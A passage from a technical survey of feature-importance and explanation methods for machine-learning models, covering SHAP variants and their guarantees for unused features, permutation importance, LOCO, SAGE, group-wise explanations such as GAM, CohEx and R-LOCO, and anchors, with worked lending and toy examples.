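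The problem comes from the corners of the table, where there are no data points. Interventional SHAP still runs the model there because it fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) make the general point that two models can agree on all the data and still have different SHAP values at those data points. Someone could therefore deliberately build a model whose explanations hide a feature it uses.

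Hiabu and colleagues also show which parts of a SHAP value cancel, by splitting a model into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction term for each group of features. The interventional SHAP value is the feature's main effect plus half of each two-way interaction, a third of each three-way interaction and so on. At (1, 0), the main effect of $x_1$ is −1 and its half of the interaction is +1, so they cancel. Hiabu and colleagues suggest averaging the absolute value of each part separately, which would give $x_1$ a score of 1 in this example. If that score is zero, the feature can be discarded over the data, because every term containing it is zero there. But the number of terms grows exponentially with the size of the largest interaction, so exact calculation is practical only for models built from small pieces, such as shallow trees.

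### Zero over every combination of values

Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep the SHAP value but calculate it for more inputs. They define the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution of values but is drawn independently of the others. The extended support is the set of inputs that this distribution can produce. For the four-point ring, this is all nine cells. Feature 1 has a SHAP value of 2 or −2 in the corners, so the SHAP values now show its influence.

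Their main theorem is that feature $i$ can be discarded over the extended support if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every point there. The extended support includes the real data, so such a feature can be discarded there too. The theorem holds whether the baseline is the original distribution or the extended one. If the data already include every combination of feature values, it is enough for the feature's ordinary SHAP value to be zero at every one of them.

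With two features, the proof takes a few lines. Write $g(x_1)$ for the average output when $x_1$ is fixed and $x_2$ is drawn from its own distribution, $h(x_2)$ for the reverse, and $m$ for the average output over the baseline. The SHAP value of feature 1 is $\tfrac12[g(x_1) - m] + \tfrac12[f(x_1,x_2) - h(x_2)]$. If it is zero, then

$$f(x_1, x_2) + g(x_1) = h(x_2) + m.$$

Suppose the equation holds for every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Averaging both sides over $x_2$ turns the left side into $2g(x_1)$ and the right side into a constant. Then $g$ is constant, so $f$ depends only on $x_2$. On the ring, however, the equation holds only at the data points, and the average over $x_2$ would include combinations where it fails.

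The general proof also splits the SHAP formula into two parts, one averaging $v(S)$ over sets that include feature $i$ and the other over sets that leave it out. The second part can't depend on $x_i$, so if the two are equal, the first can't either. The first part includes the full set of features, for which $v$ is the model's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, because of this, the first part would depend on $x_i$ if the model did. So when the two parts are equal, the model can't depend on $x_i$. This is hard to prove because, when features are correlated, averaging over them in a different order can give a different result. They handle this with Lie algebra, which deals with operations whose order matters.

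### When the average is small but not zero

Real averages are rarely exactly zero. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and $d$ features, suppose the aggregate SHAP value of feature $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$, with both the baseline and the inputs taken from the extended distribution $\mu^*$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2\varepsilon.$$

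The decomposition used by Hiabu and colleagues helps explain the factor $d^2$. A SHAP value includes at least $1/d$ of every term that involves the feature. When the features are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, so they can't cancel across the whole distribution as they do on the ring. The mean squared SHAP value is therefore at least $1/d^2$ of the squared error from removing all the terms.

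The bound is loose. With ten features and an average of 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting ½ would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the bound is informative only if the average is below 0.0025. With the 140 features of Xiang and colleagues, the average would have to be below about 0.000013.

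An intermediate step in the proof gives a more useful bound on the error, $d^2$ times the mean *squared* SHAP value. If a feature's SHAP value were 0.001 or −0.001 for every input to the ten-feature model, the mean squared error would be at most 0.0001 and the typical error at most 0.01. Analysts who want to discard features would do better to average the squared SHAP values.

### Kernel SHAP and the shuffled table

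With 20 features, an exact SHAP value involves more than a million subsets, so most software for general models uses Kernel SHAP. It draws subsets $S$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and fits a linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are in $S$. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values, constrained to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. As Sarpong and Commey explain, using every subset with these weights gives the exact SHAP values.

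Bhattacharjee and colleagues knew of no bound on how far Kernel SHAP could be from the exact values with a limited sample. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint (2026)* has since provided error bounds. Under some conditions, these require the number of sampled subsets to grow only slightly faster than the number of features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead proved their result for Kernel SHAP directly. With unlimited data, its output is also a weighted combination of the quantities $v(S)$, and the weights have the properties that the earlier proof needs. The bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the average Kernel SHAP score in the sample and its limit. As the sample grows, $\eta$ shrinks to zero, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

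The resulting algorithm needs no change to the SHAP software or the model:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately, so that the values in a row no longer belong together.
2. Run Kernel SHAP on the shuffled rows, using the shuffled table as the baseline too.
3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

Here is one possible shuffle of the four-point ring. With two features, Kernel SHAP can use every subset, so its values are exact.

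| Original row $(x_1, x_2)$ | Shuffled row | Model's output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average for $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1, so the feature no longer looks unused. But four rows are too few for a real test. One shuffle in six would put every row back on one of the original four points and give $x_1$ a score of 0 again. In a large table with the same proportions, the average would approach 0.5 for both features.

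These theorems cover interventional SHAP and Kernel SHAP. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues described their tree algorithm as estimating conditional expectations by default and treating features as independent only as an option. An analyst using tree software should therefore check which version of SHAP it calculates.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee applies only to low scores. In the shuffled table, $x_2$ scores well above zero, but the output on the real data never depends on it once $x_1$ is known. Its score comes from rows such as (1, 1), which don't occur in the real data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, 2026) warn that shuffling can create retired children, or people who graduated from high school before they were born. A model's outputs for such people are extrapolations, and a feature that affects only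 those outputs may be irrelevant in practice.

Borgonovo and colleagues prefer to transform each feature to a normal distribution, then shuffle only the part that the other features can't predict. This keeps the new rows close to the real ones, but it wouldn't fix the test for unused features. On the four-point ring, the influence of $x_1$ shows up only in the unrealistic corners. If the analyst explained only realistic rows and SHAP still filled in missing features independently, the score would be zero again.

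A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people, as in the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues. Shuffling can hide the effect further if the affected group is defined by features that occur together. Suppose a lender's model refers an application to the fraud team only if two warning flags are both set and the applicant lives in the east of the city. The flags always appear together, for 1% of applicants, and half of applicants live in the east, both among those with the flags and among those without. After shuffling, both flags are set in only 0.01% of rows. The aggregate SHAP value of the address is then 0.00005. With three features, the theorem limits the mean squared error from ignoring the address to 0.00045. Among real applicants, the best prediction without the address is ½ for everyone with the flags, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0025, more than five times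 that limit. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's error is an average over the shuffled rows.

The ordinary aggregate SHAP value would be a better warning in this case. It is 0.00335, 67 times the shuffled value, because the flags stay together in the real data. Calculating both averages would catch this model and the ring, but two low averages still wouldn't prove that a feature has no effect on real applicants. Changing only the address for flagged applicants would show the effect without any SHAP values.

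## Importance measured over the whole model or over regions of the input

A global ranking can be computed without local scores. Permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE measure how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole set of inputs. Other methods split the inputs into groups and score the features separately in each, which can show that a model relies on different features for different groups.

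### Permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE

To calculate permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one column of the test data, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, and measures how much the model's average error rises. Let $\ell$ be the loss, such as the squared error, and let $X^{(i)}$ be an input whose value for feature $i$ comes from another row. The importance is

$$\text{PI}_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X^{(i)}), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr].$$

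LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", removes the feature altogether. The analyst trains a new model $f_{-i}$ on the remaining features and compares the two models' errors:

$$\text{LOCO}_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_{-i}(X_{-i}), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr].$$

Permutation importance describes one fixed model. LOCO tests whether a retrained model could predict as well without a feature, so it does not measure how much the original model uses that feature.

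Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to accuracy. Write $f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ for the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $f_\varnothing$ for its average output. The value of $S$ is the reduction in loss compared with always predicting that average:

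$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

A feature's SAGE value comes from the SHAP formula with $w$ in place of $v$. The values for all features add up to the model's total improvement over the constant prediction.

SAGE is also an average of local scores. For a single input $x$ with true outcome $y$, let

$$w_{x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\varnothing, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y).$$

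The Shapley values of $w_{x,y}$ divide up the reduction in loss on that one prediction, so they are SHAP values of the loss instead of the output. $w(S)$ is the average of $w_{x,y}(S)$ over all inputs, and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts such values with fixed weights. Averaging before applying the formula therefore gives the same result as averaging afterwards:

$$\text{SAGE}_i = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\bigl[\phi_i(w_{X,Y})\bigr].$$

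Unlike the aggregate SHAP value, this average doesn't need absolute values. The sign of a SHAP value of the loss shows whether the feature made the prediction better or worse, so a feature that usually helps gets a positive average.

Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE directly, without first explaining each input precisely. In their tests, this took between 100 and 10,000 times fewer runs of the model than averaging the local values. Estimating SAGE can still be slow. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a simulation study of large pretrained models for tables, used SAGE only with 10 features because 50 would have required too much computation.

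### Output and accuracy

The aggregate SHAP value measures changes in the model's output, so an analyst can calculate it without knowing any true outcomes. The other three measures concern accuracy. A model that has learned something false shows the difference. Suppose the true outcome is $Y = x_1$, the model returns $x_1 + x_2$, and the two features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1. With the squared error as the loss, the scores are:

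| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate SHAP value | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1 | −1 |
| LOCO, with the best possible model for each set of features | 1 | 0 |

The output depends equally on both features, so their aggregate SHAP values are equal. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces one random error with another of the same size, so its permutation importance is zero even though the model uses it for every prediction. SAGE gives $x_2$ a negative score because the model would be more accurate without it. For a single prediction, the SHAP value of the loss for $x_2$ is 0 when the features are equal and −2 when they differ, and these values average −1. LOCO gives $x_2$ a score of zero because it would not improve a well-trained model.

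All four rows are correct. A lender needs the first row to learn what drives its decisions and the last to learn which data are worth buying. An accuracy measure can also describe the model's output if the analyst replaces the true outcomes with its predictions. Permutation importance would then be 2 for both features.

Negative or falling SAGE values are useful for finding errors. Covert and colleagues trained a model on data from a bank's marketing campaign, then tested it on a copy in which every month was off by one. The SAGE value for the month was much lower than on the correct data. The aggregate SHAP value is calculated without the outcomes, so it couldn't show that the month no longer helped the model predict them.

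### Correlated features

Correlation affects each measure differently. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulate two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.6, where only the first affects the outcome. The estimated SAGE value of the second was still clearly above zero. The exact values are easy to calculate if both features have a variance of 1 and the model correctly returns $x_1$. The last two columns show what happens if the second feature is a perfect copy of the first:

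| Measure | $x_1$, correlation 0.6 | $x_2$, correlation 0.6 | $x_1$, perfect copy | $x_2$, perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE, observational | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, interventional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

LOCO falls because the second feature can partly replace the first. If the second were a perfect copy of the first, both would score zero, although removing both would leave nothing to predict from. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with images. Covert and colleagues found LOCO scores meaningless for a network that recognises handwritten digits, because removing a single pixel and retraining the network hardly affects its performance.

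Observational SAGE, the version defined above, divides credit between correlated features, so it gives some to a feature the model ignores. In practice, Covert and colleagues fill in the missing features from their marginal distributions. The result of this interventional version depends less on the information in each feature and more on how the model works.

Permutation importance and interventional SAGE both run the model on combinations of values that may never occur. They look unaffected in the table only because the model there is so simple. The earlier model $f = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ has two features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the true outcome is $x_1$, the model makes no errors on real data. But shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error to 60.5, and shuffling $x_2$ raises it to 50, while always predicting ½ would give an error of only 0.25. *A Guide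 to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) warns that both methods require assumptions about feature independence that are usually unrealistic.

A conditional version of permutation importance avoids most impossible combinations. As *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) explains, the analyst predicts feature $i$ from the other features and shuffles only the prediction errors. This needs an extra regression for each feature, but fitting it is usually simpler than retraining the whole model for LOCO. If another feature is a perfect copy of feature $i$, there are no prediction errors to shuffle, so the importance of feature $i$ is zero, as with LOCO.

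Statisticians disagree about whether LOCO's lower score for correlated features is a fault. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect "correlation distortion" and want importance in a linear model to equal the squared coefficient, whatever the correlations. Reyero Lobo and colleagues think the answer depends on the purpose. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much of the same information, so someone measuring what each adds would want lower scores for both, but someone who only wants to find useful predictors would not. At minimum, Reyero Lobo and colleagues require that a feature score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome to what the other features provide. LOCO meets this requirement if no feature is an exact function of the others, but observational SAGE doesn't.

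These differences matter more in some data sets than in others. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and checked how well the total importance of each subset predicted the model's performance. On the bank data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE, 0.992 for permutation importance and 0.978 for LOCO. On the German Credit data, it was about 0.957 for both SAGE and permutation importance, but only 0.262 for LOCO. SAGE had the highest correlation on three of the five data sets, though its lead over permutation importance was never large.

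Errors in training also affect importance estimates. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the error in a LOCO estimate depends on how far the fitted models fall short of the best possible ones. For SAGE, the error depends on these shortfalls combined over all subsets of features.

### Whether local scores should average to the global one

It would be odd if age were crucial to a lender's model overall but did not matter to its prediction for any applicant. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) turns this intuition into two requirements. The global value of each set of features should be the average of its local values, and the global importance of each feature should be the average of its local importances.

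SAGE meets both requirements because the Shapley formula is linear. Harel and colleagues prove that another measure, marginal contribution importance (MCI), can't. It scores a feature by the largest improvement it brings when added to any set of other features, so that a useful feature doesn't lose credit because a similar one is present. Here is a simple case with two equally common inputs and features A and B:

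| | Value of A alone | Value of B alone | Value of both | Largest contribution of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The local importances of A average 1, but averaging the values first gives an importance of 0.5. This hides the fact that A contributes most on its own for the first input and most alongside B for the second. The aggregate SHAP value has a similar problem because taking absolute values isn't linear either.

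A score can fail these requirements without being wrong, but then we can't assume that the global score summarises the local ones. Harel and colleagues also prove that a score with SHAP's properties can't always be the same for a model as for the data, even if the model predicts perfectly. For example, if the data include height in both centimetres and inches, a model may use only one of them, although both are equally informative about the outcome.

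### One small set of features for all inputs

Instead of scoring every feature, an analyst can look for a small set that nearly determines the model's predictions. Koriche and Bounia look for the set $K$ of at most $k$ features that maximises

$$R(K) = \Pr\bigl[f(x) = f(z)\bigr], \qquad x \sim \mathcal{D}, \quad z \sim \mathcal{D}(\,\cdot \mid z_K = x_K).$$

$R(K)$, the score described earlier, is the probability that two inputs $x$ and $z$ get the same label if they agree on $K$. The local version fixes $x$ and varies only $z$, so $R(K)$ is the average of the local scores over $x$.

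The earlier lender approves only applicants with both a job and a guarantor. Suppose half of applicants have each, independently. With no features fixed, two random applicants get the same decision with probability 5/8. Fixing whether they have a job raises this to 3/4 on average, and fixing both features raises it to 1. For a single applicant, however, fixing a feature can lower the probability. The lender refuses an applicant with a job but no guarantor. A random applicant has a 3/4 chance of getting the same decision, but a random applicant with a job has only a 1/2 chance.

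Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that adding a feature never lowers the global score, whatever the model. This makes good global explanations easier to find than local ones. When the distribution is a fixed dataset, they show that an efficient algorithm can find a global explanation within a constant factor of the smallest possible size, even for a neural network. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor for local explanations.

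Koriche and Bounia object that a data set covers a tiny share of the possible inputs when there are many features, so an explanation that fits it may miss interactions elsewhere. They consider every combination of feature values, with the features independent. Their algorithm returns a set $K$ that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, satisfies

$$R(K) \ge \max_{|K'| \le k} R(K') - \varepsilon.$$

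The running time is polynomial in the number of features $d$, in $(ck/\varepsilon)^k$ and in $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $c$ is the largest number of values any feature can take. The method relies on an identity. If the labels are −1 and +1 and $f_K(x)$ is the average label of inputs that match $x$ on $K$, then

$$R(K) = \tfrac12\bigl(1 + \mathbb{E}[f_K(x)^2]\bigr).$$

The algorithm splits the model into effects of single features and of combinations of features, finds the large effects, drops features that contribute little to them, and tries every set of up to $k$ of the remaining features.

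A simpler, greedy method adds whichever feature helps most at each step, but it can fail when features interact. Koriche and Bounia built a model in which one feature helps on its own, while several others help only as a complete set. With three or more features allowed, the greedy method picked the first feature and made no further progress in 28 of 30 runs, while their algorithm found the right set every time.

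The advantage was smaller on real data. For neural networks trained on nine data sets, their algorithm found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy method. But the greedy method's score was never more than 0.018 below the best on the data sets they report in detail. With five features, one run of their algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes on those data sets, while the greedy method took a fraction of a second. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.35, as in their experiments, the theorem guarantees little for a score that is never below ½, and the accuracy they observed was far better than that guarantee.

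Because the method assumes that features are independent, its explanations can partly describe inputs that cannot occur. For a model trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the best three features were whether someone was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences, and whether they were under 25. Two random people who match on all three get the same prediction 86% of the time. That figure includes people who are both over 31 and under 25, because the calculation treats the two age features as independent.

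### Grouping similar explanations

A single set of scores can't describe a model that treats different groups differently. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduced Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which clusters the explanations of individual predictions. For each cluster, it reports one typical explanation and the share of inputs the cluster covers.

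GAM first takes the absolute value of each local importance and divides by the total, so that every explanation adds up to 1. It then measures how differently two explanations rank the features. If feature $i$ has rank $\pi(i)$ and weight $\pi_w(i)$ in one explanation, and $\sigma(i)$ and $\sigma_w(i)$ in the other, one of the two distances it offers is

$$\sum_{i<j} u_i u_j\, \mathbb{1}\bigl[(\pi(i)-\pi(j))(\sigma(i)-\sigma(j)) < 0\bigr], \qquad u_i = \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i).$$

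Each pair of features that the two explanations rank in opposite orders adds to the distance, and heavily weighted pairs add more. The algorithm then looks for $K$ of the explanations, called medoids, that are as close as possible to the others in their clusters.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on a neural network trained on artificial data in which feature A alone was useful for half of the inputs and feature B alone for the other half. They explained 2,000 predictions with LIME. GAM found one group of 953 inputs, with a weight of 0.93 on A, and another of 1,047, with a weight of 0.95 on B. When A was the useful feature for 75% of inputs, the group for A contained 72% of inputs. The group sizes show how many inputs depend on each feature, so they support a claim about typical use that an overall average can't.

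The evidence from real data is weaker. On a data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms, GAM produced three groups with nearly the same top features, so the division told the analyst little. In a user study, 55 people recruited online saw GAM's charts for a credit model and had to remove the three least important features. In 94% of cases, they picked the three that the researchers had filled with random noise. This shows that people could read the charts and that the noise features scored low, but not that the groups were right. Another 55 people, who worked in credit modelling, split almost evenly between preferring GAM, preferring LIME's submodular pick and having no preference.

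### Recalculating importance inside each group

SHAP and LIME scores for an input can reflect parts of the model that aren't used for that input. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CohEx* that averaging the scores over a group doesn't remove this influence.

CohEx therefore recalculates each local explanation using only the group's members as data. In the switch model, which returns $x_1$ when $s = 0$ and $x_2$ when $s = 1$, the ordinary absolute SHAP values at an input with $s = 1$ are 0.45 for $x_1$ and 0.55 for $x_2$. If the baseline contains only inputs with $s = 1$, these values become 0 and 1, which matches what the model does for those inputs. But $s$ also gets a score of 0, because it never varies within the group. Since $s$ only determines which group an input belongs to, the explanation is incomplete without a description of the group.

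Changing the groups changes the explanations, and the explanations determine which groups make sense. CohEx therefore alternates between the two. It looks for $k$ groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in X_j} \lVert \omega(X_j, x) - e_j\rVert^2 + \lambda\sqrt{\max\!\left(\frac{k-k^*}{n},\, 0\right)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $\omega(X_j, x)$ is the explanation of $x$ based only on its group, and $e_j$ is the group's average explanation. The analyst chooses $k^*$, the expected number of groups, and $\lambda$, the penalty for exceeding it. Each input belongs to the group whose centre is nearest in feature values, so the groups can't overlap.

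Meng and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour outside each group still affected the group's explanation. They randomised the model's predictions outside the group and measured how much the explanation changed. For a model of bicycle rentals, the change was 0.50 with CohEx and between 2.5 and 3.6 with three other methods. However, CohEx's groups varied between runs. On an index where identical groupings score 100% and chance agreement scores about 0%, repeated runs of CohEx scored 44% on the bicycle data and 33% on images of digits. A method that splits the data with a decision tree scored 100% on both.

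### R-LOCO

Amoukou and Brunel base their groups on LOCO instead of local explanations. Their method, R-LOCO, has four steps:

1. Train one model on all the features and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every input, record how much the loss rises when each feature is missing. This gives each input its own list of LOCO scores.
3. Cluster the inputs by these lists.
4. Average the scores in each cluster and use the averages to explain all its members.

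A new input gets the explanation of the cluster whose members are closest to it in feature values. The published rule sums the distances to each cluster's members without dividing by the number of members, which would favour small clusters.

For the switch model, with the model's output as the outcome and the best possible reduced models, the squared-error scores are:

| Inputs | Share | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Switch |
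|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0$, $x_1 = x_2$ | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $s=0$, $x_1 \ne x_2$ | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| $s=1$, $x_1 = x_2$ | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $s=1$, $x_1 \ne x_2$ | 5% | 0 | 1 | 3.24 |

Unlike SHAP, the method gives $x_1$ a score of zero wherever the model doesn't use it. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that follow a different linear formula in each box of the input space. If a cluster lies entirely inside one box, the scores of features that don't set the boxes' borders depend only on that box's formula. If some of the cluster's members lie in other boxes, the error grows in proportion to their share.

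They tested R-LOCO on three artificial models that switch between formulas. The first returns $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise, with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The second uses squares and square roots, and the third uses products of features. For each input, they counted how many of the features in the active formula appeared among the method's top-ranked features, leaving out the features that control the switching. Averages over 50 runs were:

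| Method | Linear formulas | Non-linear formulas | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, inputs clustered by feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

LOCO gives the same ranking for every input, so in the first model it can't do better than 50% on average. The gap between R-LOCO's results with its own groups and with the true groups shows how much the method depends on the clustering, especially when features interact.

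The first published figure for SHAP, 41%, is surprisingly low. When $x_6 \le 0$, the exact SHAP values in the first model are $0.75x_1$, $0.75x_2$, $0.25x_3$ and $0.25x_4$. Ranking these by absolute value would put the active features in the top two about 80% of the time. R-LOCO would still do better, but by a much smaller margin. The test also suits R-LOCO's purpose more than SHAP's, because it counts only the features in the active formula.

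Amoukou and Brunel also trained boosted-tree models on diabetes and California housing data. They set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's error rose. On the diabetes data, zeroing R-LOCO's top features raised the error most, however many features were zeroed. On the housing data, this held for the first three features, after which another regional method did slightly better. Clustering SHAP values gave no improvement over ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data. Setting a feature to zero can create unrealistic inputs, so these results partly reflect how the models extrapolate.

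R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, which helps an auditor who can't run the model. But if the table contains true outcomes instead of the model's predictions, the scores describe those outcomes, not the model. Within each group, R-LOCO still has LOCO's difficulty with correlated features.

### Choosing and describing the groups

The number of groups can change the conclusion. K-means, a common clustering method, minimises the squared distance between each point and its group's average. With three groups, it would separate the switch model's two branches and split the smaller one in two. With two groups, it would isolate the inputs in the last row of the table, because their switch score is so high, and combine all the others. The average squared distance would be 0.095, compared with 0.263 for the division by branch. One input in twenty would then get an explanation that ranks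 $x_1$ first even though the model returns $x_2$.

Analysts, including Ibrahim and colleagues, often choose the number of groups with a silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups. Using more groups can improve the results. When Amoukou and Brunel used k-means with 2, 4, 8 and 20 groups on their second model, the success rates were 92%, 83%, 93% and 96%. But twenty explanations are harder to read than two, and small groups give less precise averages.

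The choice of distance determines which differences between explanations affect the clustering. Under GAM's formula, an explanation with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 is at distance zero from one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, because both rank the features in the same order. It is further from one with weights of 0.49 and 0.51, even though those weights are almost the same. R-LOCO's squared scores don't record the direction of a feature's effect. If a model returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it's negative, both features get a score of $x_2^2$ in either case, so the clustering can't separate the two cases. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed differences to each input's list of scores. For images, the distance between two importance maps means little unless the objects are in the same place, which is why Meng and colleagues used digits that were already centred.

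The group sizes also depend on the local method. On the artificial data where A and B were each useful for half of the inputs, Ibrahim and colleagues got groups of 953 and 1,047 with LIME, but 610 and 1,390 with Integrated Gradients, where the sizes varied greatly with the reference input. A claim about the share of inputs for which the model relies on A therefore needs to name the method and its settings.

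A group is most useful if an analyst can describe who belongs to it. GAM clusters explanations without regard to the feature values, so applicants with little in common may end up together. An analyst can list them and compare their averages, but may not find a rule that picks them out. CohEx's groups occupy separate regions, but each is defined only by its members being closer to its centre than to the others. Meng and colleagues suggest that future work define the groups with rules instead.

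One way to describe the groups is to train a small decision tree to predict each input's group. When Amoukou and Brunel did this for their first model, the tree split first on whether $x_6$ was above zero, the same condition that determines which formula the model uses. When they clustered the inputs by feature values instead, the tree split first on $x_5$, which the model doesn't use.

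## Testing whether an explanation holds for other inputs

If a lender gives "no guarantor" as its reason for refusing an applicant, the applicant will expect it to refuse other people without a guarantor too. Anyone with access to more of the lender's decisions can check this. To do so, they need to know which other inputs the explanation covers and what the model should do with them, but a list of importance scores usually doesn't include this information.

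### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, designed a type of explanation that specifies both. An anchor is a rule $A$ made of conditions that the explained input $x$ meets. Its precision is the share of inputs meeting the conditions that get the same prediction as $x$, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet them:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\bigr], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr\bigl[z \text{ meets } A\bigr].$$

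The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is very likely above a threshold (0.95 in the experiments).

Take the earlier lender that approves only applicants with both a job and a guarantor, where half of applicants have each, independently. For a refused applicant with a job but no guarantor, the possible rules are:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
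| None | 75% | 100% |
| Has a job | 50% | 50% |
| No guarantor | 100% | 50% |
| Has a job and no guarantor | 100% | 25% |

The search starts with no conditions and adds one at a time, running the model on sampled inputs to estimate each rule's precision. Here it would return "no guarantor", which correctly predicts the decision for half of all applicants but gives no information about the other half.

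The first row shows why a rule's precision needs to be compared with the model's overall refusal rate. If a model refused 96% of applicants, a rule with no conditions would pass the 0.95 threshold, and so could a rule based on a feature the model ignores.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a neural network that labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gave "not" a positive weight, so someone who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would expect the wrong effect. The anchor was the pair of words "not" and "bad", so it applies only to sentences that contain both.

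"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" tested anchors on data about income, reoffending and loans, with three models for each. On new inputs that met an anchor's conditions, the anchor matched the model's prediction 93–100% of the time on average. LIME's linear models, applied to every new input, matched it only 66–81% of the time. But on average only 1.1–28.6% of inputs met an anchor's conditions, depending on the data and model. For one model of reoffending, where the average was 4.8%, ten anchors chosen by a version of submodular pick together covered about half of the inputs.

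In one study, 26 students predicted a model's output for new inputs or answered "I don't know". After one explanation of the income model, those who saw an anchor answered 43% of the questions and got all of those right. Those who saw a LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. On the reoffending data, though, both groups were about 98% accurate after one explanation, and the LIME group answered more than twice as many questions.

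Anchors are least useful for borderline predictions. When the income model gave one man a 57% probability of a high income, his anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, age group and occupation, so it would apply to few other people.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, extended this kind of test to other methods. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency asks whether other photographs with the same explanation also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency asks whether every photograph containing a zebra gets that label, even if its own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". If $e(x)$ is the explanation of $x$, the two measures are

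$$m^c(x) = \Pr\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr], \qquad m^s(x) = \Pr\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\bigr].$$

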